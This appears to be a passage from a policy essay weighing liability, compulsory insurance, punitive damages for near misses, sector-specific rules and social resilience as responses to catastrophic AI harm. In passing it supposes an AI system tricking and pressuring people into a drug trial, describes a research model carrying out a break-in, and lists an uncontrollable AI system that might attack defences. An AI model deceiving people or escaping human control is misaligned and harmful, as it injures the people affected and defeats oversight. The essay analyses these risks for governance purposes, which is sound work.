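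A company's ability to pay for the harm it causes matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a training run with a 0.1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

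Such a company would also not care whether the harm was $500 billion or $5 trillion, a problem that Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also describes. Liability works much better for harms that a company could survive paying for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion bill, but that most AI start-ups could not, with Anthropic as a possible exception.

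Some start-ups have since grown much larger. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter, although it made an operating loss. But a company's value is a poor guide to what it could pay after a disaster, because much of that value could vanish as soon as investors learned that the company was responsible.

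### Insurance and near misses

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. But an insured company may take less care because someone else will pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance is most likely to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company already loses business when its product injures customers.

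Insurers also avoid covering those harms. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. In the example, a policy of that size would add a fair premium of $20 million to the company's existing expected loss of $50 million. The total of $70 million is only 14% of the expected harm.

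Trout wants a law that makes the few leading developers insure against catastrophe, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows from nuclear power, where operators are strictly liable up to a cap and must carry insurance. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but they don't yet know how to make AI safe. However, Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay, so bankruptcy would usually limit the developer's losses before the cap did.

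Under Weil's version of compulsory insurance, the required coverage would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor set aside enough money itself could not deploy the model. This resembles approval regulation, with an insurer in place of the regulator, and depends on the same capability tests. The insurance requirement would also have to apply from the start of training to cover a model that its developer never deploys.

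He also proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, for near misses. In his example, an AI system tricks and pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive an extra $20 million.

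That is 200 times the compensation. American courts dislike such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness before awarding extra damages. Legislators could change both rules, but juries would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If this jury had chosen 0.02%, the extra damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem and must guess earlier, with less evidence. This is true of a regulator deciding whether to ban a training run, but much less true of one that requires every test environment to be isolated.

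Near misses also have to happen before anyone can sue over them. If only one in ten such systems caused a small accident first, the average developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm, unless juries multiplied the award by ten. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. He would base damages partly on how closely small and large accidents are connected.

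### The price of knowing

Ramakrishnan points out that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that nobody understands yet. This problem is harder to fix by adjusting damages. Under negligence rules, a memo describing a new danger can become evidence that the company foresaw it. Strict liability removes some of this incentive to stay ignorant, but punitive damages could bring it back.

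OpenAI chose to publish its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but a company facing billions of dollars in damages might publish far less. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks regulation that applies before harm occurs is urgently needed, even though he defends a form of liability. The earlier *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave lawsuits a supporting role, mainly to fill gaps until better regulation arrives.

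In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests letting developers choose to be certified by a government-authorised private body. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer. This might make companies more open about misuse. But victims would have no claim against the developer even if the certifier's standards were too low, and the proposal doesn't cover what a company's own agents do during testing.

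### Rules for hospitals, banks and roads

Rules on use apply to a particular job, such as reading X-rays or approving loans. A medical regulator already knows what a missed diagnosis does to a patient, and can apply the same standard whichever model a hospital uses. Howell, who doubts that risk management can work for general-purpose models, prefers such rules.

They can also catch failures that a developer would miss. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed about two-thirds of the cases at a Michigan hospital, though its maker had reported much better results. Testing the program on the hospital's own patients revealed the problem more convincingly than any inspection of the developer's training methods would have.

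Professionals in such fields also have their own reasons for caution. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns already slow the spread of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. For most everyday uses of AI, sector-specific rules are probably the best protection available.

Rules on use don't help when there is no user to regulate. No hospital or bank had adopted the OpenAI research model that carried out most of the July 2026 break-in, so no sector's rules covered the harm. Rules on use also depend on users obeying them. Hacking and poisoning people are already crimes, and a licensing requirement won't deter someone who intends to commit them.

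The second problem is worst when a developer publishes a model's weights (the file containing its parameters) or a thief steals them. Nobody can recall the copies. Kretschmer and colleagues would hold whoever adapts an open model primarily liable, which works for a business but not for a terrorist. Once copies are circulating, the remaining options are to catch the people who misuse the model and to protect their targets.

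### Protecting the targets

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want such protection to become central. They call society's resilience "the most neglected component today" and see making models behave as intended as only one of many defences. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping such models away from dangerous people.

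The case for social resilience is persuasive because good defences work against any model, including stolen or foreign models that domestic rules can't reach. Defenders also don't need to predict what a training run will produce. A hospital with offline backups can recover its records whether a person, an AI agent or a contractor's mistake destroyed them.

It is less clear whether resilience is still neglected. Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But funding takes time to improve protection. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against its risks. In software, AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many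 Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review of Anthropic's public list counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers.

Defences also have to improve as attacks increase, just to keep losses steady. Suppose they stop 99% of 1,000 attacks a year, so ten succeed. If AI raises the number of attacks to 100,000, the same defences let 1,000 through, and they would have to stop 99.99% to get back to ten. Society can tolerate 1,000 successful frauds a year, but not ten engineered epidemics.

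| Harm | How well defences can absorb it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forged messages | Well | The number of attempts |
| Break-ins through software flaws | Fairly well | How quickly people install fixes |
| Failures of power or water supplies | Partly | One fault can hit many operators at once |
| A new epidemic | Poorly at first | Vaccines take months |
| An AI system beyond anyone's control | Unknown | It might attack the defences too |

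Defences work best against harms that are small, frequent and reversible, because people can learn from each one and repair the damage, and worst against harms that spread faster than people can respond. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine remarkably quickly, that December. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths.

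Defenders also need warning, and they often depend on developers for it. A software company can prepare for a model with new hacking skills only if it knows the model exists. A duty to report new capabilities during development would therefore make society's defences more effective. Kapoor and colleagues call for a broad portfolio of measures rather than resilience alone.

Liability, rules on use and resilience can make many detailed rules on development unnecessary. Legislators can protect a loan applicant or a hospital patient without controlling how a company trains a model. But none of the three reliably prevents a harm that starts at a developer, costs more than the company could pay and spreads before anyone can respond. Preventing such a harm requires at least rules on containment, security and reporting during development.

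Those rules would work better alongside lawsuits than alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better, because regulators lack information and people who cause harm may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A containment rule would bind a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it a reason to fix faults that regulators hadn't foreseen. For this to work, legislators would have to ensure that a company can't escape liability simply by showing that it followed the rules.
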